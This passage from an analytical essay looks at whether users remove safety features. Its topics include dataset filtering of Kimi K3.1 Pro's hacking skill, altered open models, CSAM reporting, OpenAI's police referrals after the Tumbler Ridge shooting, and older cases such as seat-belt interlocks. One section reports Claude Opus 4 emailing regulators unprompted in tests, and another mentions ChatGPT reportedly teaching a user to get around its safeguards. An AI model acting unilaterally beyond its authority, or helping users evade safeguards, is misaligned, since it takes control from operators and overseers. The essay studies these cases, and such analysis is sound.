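In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied a partial version of this idea to a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It has the same base as Kimi K3, which was released in July and has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. According to Moonshot's Kimi blog, the difference is that K3.1 Pro received much more training after the initial phase.

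Moonshot noticed that the model became better at breaking into software as this later training went on. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later training. It removed both before publishing the weights but kept ordinary programming tasks.

The company then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version on 81.0%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

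The model kept more than four-fifths of its improvement over K3 (48 of 57.5 percentage points) without the security material. The most likely explanation is that most of the skill came from general programming. Someone who can find and fix a subtle error in a large program already has much of the skill needed to exploit one. Knowledge of particular viruses is easier to separate from the rest of biology, which may be why filtering worked better there.

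The small fall may still understate what removal can achieve. Moonshot started from an existing base model, whose initial training had presumably included plenty of text about security, whereas *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data from the beginning. The test was also becoming too easy to show differences well. If all the tasks were equally hard and the three attempts were independent, the two scores would imply success rates of 54% and 43% on a single attempt, which is a somewhat larger gap. The gap might be larger again on harder tasks.

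Moonshot said it didn't want open weights to extend what AI can do in hacking, and it justified the release by saying the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also said open access helps defenders, for example when they check old code that rarely gets a security review. Maier takes the argument seriously but notes that the comparison rests on an internal test that outsiders can't check.

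In July, the US government's AI testing center, CAISI (2026), and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the leading models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the new model matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

About five months after Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its trusted partners, anyone could download a model that did as well on these tests. AISI considers Kimi, which was trained without the security material, the first open-weight model to reach this level. AISI didn't test a version trained with that material, so its results don't show how much removing it helped.

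### Rules on model-sharing sites

Developers can't control a model after release, so other controls apply to the sites where people find altered versions. Hugging Face's content rules bind the people who upload models there. According to Lin and colleagues, the company doesn't screen for models without safeguards and acts only when users report one. The rules don't affect anyone who has already downloaded a model.

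A few accounts make most of the copies, but removing those accounts may not make the models unavailable. Garcia and colleagues found that three accounts had published 52% of the compressed copies. One of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, although the researchers don't say whether the company or the owner removed it. They report that the models remain available through other accounts and sites. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models in their count had spread to five other large platforms.

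Removing the most popular accounts would work less well than closing a seller of diesel defeat devices. The seller has technical knowledge and locks each product to one truck, while a person who re-uploads a model needs only the file. Removing the accounts would still make altered models harder for casual users to find, and Garcia and colleagues' data suggest that this matters, because the number of applications grew as the models became easier to install, well before the number of altered models jumped. Weidmann is already working to keep his program available in case the platforms remove altered models.

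### Pressure from payment companies

Payment companies have affected Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, more than its own rules had before. The site depends on card payments because it sells credits that people spend on generating pictures. 404 Media had repeatedly shown that people used the site to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

Pressure on Civitai grew over the spring of 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes a first round of bans on certain sexual content. Civitai also stopped people from earning money on content that depicted real people, and made that content harder to find. This didn't satisfy its card processor. Card payments were to stop on May 23, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major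 Blow* reports that Civitai banned all models designed to imitate real people that month, citing payment companies and new laws.

For a commercial site, losing card payments works much like a tamper lockout. The site loses a function it needs until it complies, and the payment company doesn't have to prove that any particular picture harmed someone. This power is also concerning because it lets an unelected card company force a site to drop lawful content.

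Users downloaded the models before the ban and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face in an organized effort to preserve them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Many people also went to a rival site, Tensor.Art, which announced its own limits that July under similar pressure. Payment companies can pressure each commercial site that users move to, but they have much less influence over a site that offers the files for free.

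The move probably reduced use somewhat. On Civitai, a person could find a model and generate pictures with it in one place, while someone who only has the file needs a suitable computer and software. No one seems to have measured how many people gave up.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

A "nudification" app turns an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. An EU ban on such apps has applied since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

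The ban applies to anyone who places such a system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than twice the maximum for failing to mark AI content.

The EU ban on AI nudification apps affects general image generators as well as apps made for the purpose. According to Kitson (2026), *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, providers need adequate technical safeguards against making this material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. A hosted service can keep those safeguards on its own computers, but someone who downloads a model can leave them out. The developer of a downloadable model may therefore have to show that the model itself is poor at producing such images, for example because its training data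 contained no nudity.

It is hard to say how the ban applies to downloadable models. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other duties, but not from its prohibitions. But the ban concerns AI systems, and a file of weights may not count as one until someone adds the software to run it. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

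The ban is too recent for anyone to have measured where activity moved. Companies that operate openly in Europe will probably add safeguards or withdraw, because regulators can find and fine them. Some users will turn to anonymous sites outside the EU, and others to models on their own computers, as happened after Civitai's ban. The Act's exemption for personal use may cover someone who makes a fake nude of a neighbor at home, although national criminal law may still apply.

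## Reporting users to the authorities

A feature that reports users to the authorities can lead to a police visit, while a classifier that blocks a request usually only denies the user an answer. The largest reporting system deals with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), such as photos and videos, and is much older than today's chatbots. AI companies take part in it, and some now also report users who seem likely to attack someone.

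### From a matching file to the police

In the US, companies report CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit organization that has run a reporting service called the CyberTipline since 1998. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add it to the list that companies use. A typical report then goes through four steps:

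1. NCMEC shares the file's hash, a short code that identifies the file without showing what is in it.
2. A company calculates the hash of each file its users upload and looks for a match. Many companies use hashes that barely change when someone resizes or compresses a picture.
3. After a match, an employee may look at the file. The company then reports it to NCMEC, ideally with details that identify the user.
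4. NCMEC works out where the offense probably took place and refers the report to the police there.

Matching finds only files that somebody has already identified. Companies look for new material with classifiers, which are more likely to be wrong. Anthropic uses both methods on files that people upload to its own services, and it reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2025. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. ChatGPT has many more users, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI searches more thoroughly.

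Users can't switch this feature off, because it runs on the company's computers, but the company can choose not to look for material to report. More than 2,000 companies have registered to make reports, but just over 300 made any in 2025, and only 78 were using NCMEC's hash list at the end of that year. Cost may be one reason. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a detection tool and guidance for developers, which could help companies too small to build their own tools.

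### Why US law requires reports but not searches

Federal law requires US companies to report suspected CSAM, online enticement of children and child sex trafficking once they become aware of it. It does not require them to monitor users or search for such material, so a company that never looks will have little to report and still comply with the law.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own initiative. If Congress ordered every company to scan its users' files, a court might treat the companies as agents of the government. Each scan would then be a government search without a warrant, and judges might exclude the resulting evidence from trials.

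The private-search doctrine governs what the police may do with a company's discovery. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents did not need a warrant to look at what the employees had already seen. They may need one for a search that goes further than the private one.

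Courts have had trouble applying this to hashes. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of an email's four attachments, but an NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four attachments. A federal appeals court ruled that NCMEC was part of the government or its agent, and that the analyst had searched more than AOL had. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four files that no Google employee had looked at in that case, and a police officer opened them without a warrant. Another appeals court found this unlawful, although courts in other parts of the country have ruled that a match is enough for police to open a file without a warrant. Whether police need a warrant can therefore depend on whether an employee looked at the file in step 3.

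Lawmakers face a dilemma because evidence from scanning is easiest to use in court if the scanning is voluntary, but a company can stop voluntary scanning whenever it likes.

### What the report totals measure

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files. These aren't counts of children or offenders. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique, and one child's picture has appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Five companies made more than three-quarters of the reports, so a change at one of them can affect the total more than a change in the amount of abuse does.

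Changes in the law can also affect the number of reports. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) notes that online platforms made 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to Congress making these reports mandatory between those years.

Counts of AI-related reports vary even more with the definition.

| What counts as AI-related in 2025 | Reports | Share of all reports |
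|---|---|---|
| Any link to generative AI | 1.5 million | 7% |
| The same, without Amazon's reports on training data | about 400,000 | 2% |
| Users who had, made, altered or tried to make such material with AI | 182,000 | 0.9% |

Amazon's AI division made 1.1 million of the reports after it found possible CSAM in data for training AI models. None of these contained information that could help police find an offender or a victim. The middle row comes from NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. NCMEC's breakdown in March totaled only about 330,000, mainly because it included fewer reports in which the role of AI was unclear.

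Companies probably report more AI-made files than they label as such. From 2023 through 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that reported them had labeled just over 11,000.

A report can also satisfy the law without being much use to the police. More than 10% of companies' reports in 2025 lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offense occurred. The share was over half for some companies, including Amazon's AI division, Elon Musk's xAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies. NCMEC says Amazon and xAI improved significantly in early 2026.

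### When encryption removes the hook

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. The company that carries the message can't check an attached photo against a list of known illegal images, so it loses this way of detecting what to report for all users, without any effort on their part. But encryption also protects users, including children, from hackers, dishonest employees and governments that spy on their critics.

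Reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, according to Fight the New Drug, a group that campaigns against pornography. A new way of counting let companies bundle many reports of the same viral file into one. NCMEC estimated that the 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents, so bundling accounts for 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop.

Encryption probably explains much of the remaining seven million. Meta's services made about 85% of the reports in 2023, and that December Meta began encrypting personal chats on Messenger by default. But the totals don't show how much was due to encryption rather than other changes at Meta, or whether offenders shared more or less material.

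Encryption doesn't end all reporting. WhatsApp, which had encrypted its chats end to end for years, still made about 1.4 million reports in 2023. It can check profile and group pictures, which it doesn't encrypt end to end. Users can also forward messages they have received to WhatsApp, though a recipient who wanted the material is unlikely to report it.

### Apple's plan to scan photos on the phone

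In August 2021 Apple announced a way to detect known CSAM without reading people's other photos. Before uploading a picture to iCloud, an iPhone would calculate the picture's hash, compare it with a scrambled list of hashes of known CSAM, and attach the encrypted result to the upload. Apple could decrypt the results only once an account had about 30 matches, and an employee would then check the pictures before reporting the user to NCMEC.

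The threshold was meant to protect innocent users. Suppose each innocent photo has a one in a million chance of a false match. Someone with 20,000 photos would average 0.02 false matches, and would almost never reach the threshold of 30 by chance. Apple estimated the risk of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. But within weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the hashing software from Apple's devices and produced two different images with the same hash, so a prankster might have been able to deliberately make harmless-looking pictures that matched.

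Supporters of Apple's plan, including NCMEC, argued that it could find abusers while exposing far less of everyone else's data than the scanning other companies already did on their servers. It might also have let Apple encrypt its cloud storage and still detect abusers.

The main objection was that a government could order Apple to add other pictures to the list, such as a banned political cartoon. Apple promised to refuse and to use only hashes supplied by child-safety organizations in at least two countries. Outsiders could not read the list to check its contents. Critics thought a technical ability to search private devices was dangerous whatever Apple promised, as security experts argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021).

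Apple's system was also easy to avoid, because the phone would scan only photos being uploaded to iCloud. An offender could turn off iCloud Photos and lose little more than a backup, while most innocent people would continue to be scanned. This was a very weak tamper lockout, and it would probably have caught mainly careless offenders. However, the millions of reports from services that openly scan suggest that careless offenders can be numerous.

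Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. In 2023 it said scanning could give data thieves new openings and lead to demands for wider surveillance. I find the objection about governments stronger than the one about false matches, because a higher threshold could reduce false matches but could not stop a government from changing the list.

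### How chatbot companies decide to call the police

A conventional hosted chatbot can't hide messages from its provider as Messenger can, because the provider's computers have to process a message to answer it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) explains how the company uses this access. Automated systems flag worrying conversations or accounts, and trained staff read them in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

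OpenAI treats danger to the user differently from danger to others. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* summarizes an earlier statement of the policy, under which ChatGPT steered people who wanted to hurt themselves toward help, while plans to harm others went to human reviewers and possibly the police. Police referral therefore mainly protects third parties.

Anthropic has published less about threats of violence. In its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic promises to report child sexual abuse material, activity that facilitates it, and cases where a child may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse, but its rules on violence contain no similar promise. An Anthropic help page says the company discloses user data to governments only in response to valid legal process, except in an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death. According to Tech Jacks Solutions'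 *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*, the company's 2026 privacy policy lets it give consumers' conversations to the police on its own initiative if it has a "good faith belief" that this is necessary. That policy excludes business accounts, so an employee's chats may be subject to different terms.

A company's decision to report a user is separate from cases in which the police approach the company first. OpenAI reported 75 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files in the second half of 2025 and 146 in the following six months. Those requests usually concern someone who is already a suspect, whereas a company's referral can lead the police to suspect someone for the first time.

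### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. She had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT the previous June. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) reports that OpenAI's systems flagged her conversations several times. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed them. Some staff debated whether to tell the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold for doing so. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police until after the attack.

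O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see in June. O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but it found this account only after the shooter's name became public.

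The ban therefore did little to protect anyone. She lost one account, which she could replace, and OpenAI apparently didn't know that the new account belonged to someone it had already judged dangerous enough to ban. In September, the journalist who revealed some of the conversations reported that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its own safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

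It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Canadian police said they had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had once taken guns from it, which they later returned. A report in June, about eight months before the shooting, might have led them to reexamine the case or only to make another visit.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria before the attack. O'Leary wrote that experts in mental health and behavior now helped assess difficult cases, and that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to make a referral. Under the new rules, the company would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he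 was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police (quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*).

It is easy to write a rule that would have caught a known attacker, but the same rule may also catch many harmless people. Suppose OpenAI bans 1,000 users a year for violent conversations and five of them will go on to attack someone. If it reports all 1,000, the police must investigate 995 people who would never have hurt anyone. If it reports only the 100 who seem most dangerous, the police have much less to do but may miss two of the five. Reporting all 1,000 could still be worthwhile if it prevented one mass shooting, provided that the police visits were careful and rarely did harm. Some visits would not be careful, especially when armed officers meet someone in a mental health crisis.

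OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July through September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so this is about one referral per million users or fewer. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plans, but it gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many led to arrests or were mistaken.

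The same announcement added measures that don't involve the police. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a conversation with someone who seems fixated on violence. If this happens repeatedly, OpenAI may pause the account. These measures are less drastic than a referral, but they have the same weakness as the ban, because a user whose chat ends can continue it elsewhere.

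### What Canada's bill would require

Canada's government responded on June 10 with *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which regulates social media and chatbots. Companies would have to report their criteria and procedures for notifying the police about users who might harm others, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). A new commission could issue guidance on when to notify the police. Penalties could reach C$20 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*.

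The bill would not require companies to report violent content to the police. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, had asked for this requirement and criticized its absence, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports. Like the US law on CSAM, the bill imposes no general duty to search. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* notes that the bill also exempts private messaging features, though later regulations may require companies to block uploads of CSAM.

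Emily Laidlaw, a specialist in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks Canada could create a reporting duty but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" (The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026)). The incentives support her view, because a broad duty would encourage companies to report almost anything. A company that failed to report an attacker would face fines, lawsuits and terrible publicity, while most of the harm from a wrongful report would fall on the person reported.

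Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that even the present bill would have this effect, because its obligations are unclear and its penalties high. This prediction is plausible. The Logic points out that rules on chatbots also reach more intimate material than earlier proposals on social media did. Law professor Michael Geist told the committee studying the bill that it left many issues to later regulations (Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*). The committee was still considering the bill on December 5, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

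Requiring companies to publish their criteria for reporting users seems a sensible start. It would let outsiders question those criteria before a tragedy, without pushing companies to report everyone who writes a violent story.

### Models that report on their own initiative

In all these cases, people at the company decide whether to make a report. An AI model that can send email could also make one itself. Anthropic reported this behavior in tests of Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025. In one test, the model worked for a fictional drug company and found evidence of falsified clinical trials. It had instructions to act boldly, and it emailed regulators without asking anyone.

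Many users were alarmed. Anthropic replied that the behavior was not a product feature and had occurred only in tests with unusual instructions and unusually free access to tools. The developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench, a public test based on a similar scenario, in which models from several other companies also contacted the authorities. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found large differences between model families. Instructions to act morally increased reporting, while extra tools and a more detailed description of the ordinary work reduced it.

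Anthropic has since asked Claude to rule out unauthorized reports of severe misconduct for now. In the constitution it published for the model in January 2026, Anthropic accepts that reporting could be right in principle, but says that Claude's judgment isn't good enough, that mistakes could be serious and that society has no established way to handle such reports.

For now, models probably shouldn't report users to the authorities. A model often sees only a few files and can't visit a laboratory or talk to a colleague, and someone could plant false evidence to make it accuse an innocent person. Operators would also have a strong reason to avoid a model that might report them. A dishonest operator could withhold the email tool a model needs to send a report, so most reports might be about honest companies with confusing files.

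### What a false report can do

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photos to Google's cloud, where a classifier flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. The police obtained a warrant for his data, investigated, and concluded that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore the account, and he lost his phone number and years of email and photos. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the *New York Times* in 2022.

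Hash matching would not have flagged these photos, because they were new. Human review doesn't always prevent this kind of mistake. A reviewer at Google had looked at the photos, but nothing in them showed that a doctor had requested them.

A referral over someone's words is harder to judge. Rijo describes a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accuse of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI informed the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. They held him for 54 days and released him in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and complains that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved the child's life, but the replies could matter a great deal, for instance if they showed that the farmer and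 the chatbot were writing fiction or that the chatbot had encouraged him.

Few countries publish how many reports are wrong. Ireland's police received 4,192 referrals from NCMEC in 2020, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They confirmed that 852 of these, or 20%, contained CSAM, and classed 471, or 11%, as false positives. Most referrals fell into neither group, so the error rate could be well above 11%. These figures cover one small country several years ago, and OpenAI has published nothing comparable about its police referrals.

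### Whether people stop confiding

Many people tell chatbots things they haven't told anyone else. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Someone who has violent thoughts and wants help may keep quiet for fear of being reported to the police, which leaves them without help and the public without warning of any real danger.

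Nobody appears to have measured how reporting chatbot users to the authorities affects what users say. The closest evidence comes from psychotherapy, where many US states require therapists to warn a dangerous patient's potential victims. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared states over time and found that mandatory warning laws increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists avoided patients who seemed dangerous. This is a single study, and states with such laws could differ in ways it missed, but it shows that a reporting duty could conceivably cause more violence than it prevents.

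Surveillance can also change what people read. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly 20% to 30% after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US government monitored the internet. Most of those readers were presumably just curious. Chatbot users may react less strongly, because 200 referrals a quarter is very few, or more strongly, because their conversations are more personal.

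People who want to avoid monitoring can run a model on their own computer or use a service such as Confer, created by the founder of the messaging app Signal. Confer runs its model inside sealed hardware designed to keep even the operator from reading the chats. Both options take more effort than opening ChatGPT, and someone in a crisis may not plan that far ahead. The Tumbler Ridge shooter went back to ChatGPT after her ban, at a time when OpenAI seldom publicized its referrals. Someone who has read about the arrests since then might use one of the alternatives instead.

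OpenAI could measure some of this by tracking how often users raise violent thoughts before and after a widely reported arrest, and by comparing countries with heavy and light news coverage. A fall would be hard to interpret, because some people would have left, some would have chosen their words more carefully and some would have had fewer such thoughts. But these data would be more informative than a count of referrals. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and, according to Rijo, has not said which figures it will contain.

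## Does the user's incentive predict removal?

American drivers in 1974 seem to have often disabled the interlock that kept a car from starting until they buckled their seat belts, even though it protected them. Owners of color printers seem to have mostly left alone the tracking dots that help police trace printed pages. Both cases count against the idea that people mainly remove features that benefit someone else.

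### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

From August 1973, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required new cars to have an interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Cars built from 1972 until then had only a light and a buzzer, and drivers turned these off by buckling the belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it. The interlock prevented both tricks because a sensor in the seat detected whether someone had sat down before pulling out the belt.

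*Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975) has the best figures on how drivers responded to the interlock. Observers in 19 cities recorded belt use in nearly 30,000 cars from the 1974 model year, and interviewers telephoned 2,226 drivers of such cars. One-third of the drivers interviewed said that somebody had disabled the interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% left it connected but got around it at least some of the time, for example by buckling the belt behind their back.

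Disabling seat belt interlocks became more common with time. Thirty percent of drivers who had owned the car for up to six months reported a disabled interlock, compared with 40% of those who had owned it for 15 to 18 months. The share of front-seat occupants wearing both lap and shoulder belts fell from 64% in February 1974 to 41% in November.

Even so, belt use was much higher than in 1973 cars, where about 5% of people wore both lap and shoulder belts. Part of the difference arose because the 1974 models joined the two belts in one piece. In late 1974, 51% of people in 1974 cars wore at least a lap belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a separate study in six areas that found a similar gap, 59% against 28%.

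Drivers who bypassed the interlock mostly complained of inconvenience and discomfort, or said they made short trips. Fewer than one in ten gave doubts about the safety value of belts as a main reason. Even among drivers who usually wore both belts, 41% had an unfavorable opinion of the interlock. Of all drivers, 9% reported that the car sometimes wouldn't start even after they had fastened the belt.

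In 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring seat belt interlocks or continuous buzzers. NHTSA instead required a light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds, which had almost no effect on belt use. In a 1976 rental-car test described by the Transportation Research Board, 13.1% of drivers with an eight-second warning wore their belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no warning.

Unlike a tamper lockout, the interlock allowed the engine to start normally once the owner had unplugged the sensor. A lockout would have prevented this, but it would also have stranded more drivers whose sensors were faulty.

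### Tracking dots in color printers

Many color laser printers add a pattern of tiny yellow dots to every page, visible only under magnification or blue light. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, led a team that decoded the pattern for one line of Xerox printers. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* explains that the dots record the date, the time and the printer's serial number. Investigators who find a counterfeit banknote can use the serial number to look for the printer's owner.

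Xerox and Canon developed the dots in the mid-1980s, amid fears that people would use color copiers to counterfeit money. The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, later acknowledged a deal with selected manufacturers. *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* (Schneier, 2014) notes that no law required the dots or stopped a manufacturer from dropping them.

Most users probably left their printers' tracking dots in place because they didn't know about them. The public first heard of the dots in 2004, about two decades after their invention, and many manufacturers never mentioned them to customers. The dots don't noticeably change a page, and an office that prints sales charts gains nothing by hiding them. People who need anonymity, such as dissidents and whistleblowers, do have something to lose. EFF warned that no law prevented the government from using the dots to find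 these people.

A buyer who knew about the dots could once have avoided them. In EFF's *List of Printers Which Do or Do Not Display Tracking Dots*, none of the 14 Oki or four Samsung models showed yellow dots. EFF has since warned that recent color laser printers probably all add some tracking code, visible or not. As far as EFF knows, other kinds of printers don't deliberately add their serial numbers, so a buyer may still be able to avoid tracking codes by choosing an inkjet.

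Hiding the dots has also become easier. TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) describes a study of 1,286 pages from 141 printers. After the study, the university's researchers released a free program that covers the code with extra dots. Nobody appears to have counted its users, so the claim that few people hide the dots is an inference from how little most people would gain by it.

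### Currency detection in copiers and software

Some color copiers stop when they detect a certain pattern of five small circles, which many banknotes contain. On some US bills, the circles are the zeros in small yellow numbers. Image-editing software relies instead on a digital watermark that central banks put into the design of a note. Software that finds the watermark won't process the image and shows a message about the rules on copying money. In *Software Detection of Currency*, Murdoch (2004) showed that two popular programs recognized parts of banknotes from which he had erased the circles. Both programs contained code from Digimarc, the company that makes the watermark.

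The governors of the G10 central banks authorized this system in May 2000. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which developed it, says hardware and software companies adopted it voluntarily. The central banks pay for it. According to Digimarc's *2025 Annual Report*, they provided 41% of the company's revenue that year, under a contract that runs through 2029. Software companies got the detection code for free, so they had little financial reason to leave it out.

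Adobe put the code into Photoshop CS without telling customers, because the central banks had asked it not to. Users found out in January 2004, after one of them tried to open a picture of a $20 bill. CBS News' *Secret Software Angers Customers* reports that users flooded Adobe's message boards with complaints about censorship and fears that Adobe would block other kinds of pictures next. Adobe's product manager, Kevin Connor, replied that "the average consumer is never going to encounter this". Adobe had partly ensured this by rejecting earlier versions that, according to Murdoch, flagged too many innocent images.

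Connor also argued that customers benefit. In a draft statement that Foster (2004) forwarded to US officials in *Cat's out of the bag*, Connor compared counterfeit money to a hot potato, since whoever holds it last bears the loss. This is true, but the benefit to any one Photoshop user is tiny.

Users found ways around the detector almost at once. A Wired article quoted on Princeton CITP's *Photoshop and Currency* called it "little more than a speed bump". But a weak barrier can still be useful if most offenders are amateurs. The security expert Bruce Schneier praised the detector at the time because "it stops the casual counterfeiter". Richard Wall of the Bank of Canada told CBS News that counterfeiting had once taken skill and elaborate equipment, but that people now made nearly all of Canada's counterfeit money with home computers and inkjet printers.

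Schneier is much less optimistic about a similar plan for guns. In May 2026 New York enacted a law requiring 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts, from 2029 at the earliest. While the proposal was pending, Schneier wrote in *3D Printer Surveillance* that this "just won't work". Lieb (2026) reports in *First-of-its-kind law in New York* that the trade association for 3D printing supports the law but also expects it to fail.

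Central banks can add a watermark to their notes for software to detect, but someone who designs an illegal gun won't add one. A 3D printer's software will therefore have to identify gun parts by their shape, and a harmless pipe can look like part of a gun. Stricter software would interrupt more people who are making ordinary things, giving them a reason to disable it.

### The cases side by side

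In the table, "unknown" means that no one appears to have published a removal rate.

| Feature | Who benefits | Cost to the user | Effort to remove or evade | Rival without it | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | The user | Discomfort and delay on every trip | Low: unplug a sensor | Only older cars | 33% of drivers, or 46% with those who got around it |
| Diesel emission controls | People who breathe the exhaust | Upkeep, and some power or fuel economy | High: up to $4,500 | Only older trucks | About 15% of trucks, or 9% from confirmed sales |
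| Recording light on Meta's glasses | Bystanders | None, unless filming secretly | Low for a cover, higher for the light itself | Phones and other cameras | Under 0.1% of glasses, counting detected tampering |
| Visible logo on AI pictures | Viewers | A blemish on the picture | Low | Many | Unknown |
| Invisible marks in AI pictures | Viewers | Almost none | Low for metadata, higher for pixel watermarks | Many | Unknown |
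| Watermark in Claude's text | Readers | Possible suspicion or accusations | Low | ChatGPT outside the EU | Unknown |
| Classifiers on hosted models | Possible victims of misuse | Blocked requests, mainly for specialists | High | Downloadable models | Unknown |
| Refusals in downloadable models | Possible victims of misuse | Blocked requests | Low: download an altered copy | Models without refusal training | Unknown, but thousands of altered models exist |
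| Reports on chatbot users | Possible victims of violence or abuse | Lost privacy, possible police visit | Users can't remove it | Models on the user's own computer | Unknown |
| Printer tracking dots | Police and central banks | Lost anonymity, which few notice | Low for those who know | Inkjets and some older models | Unknown |
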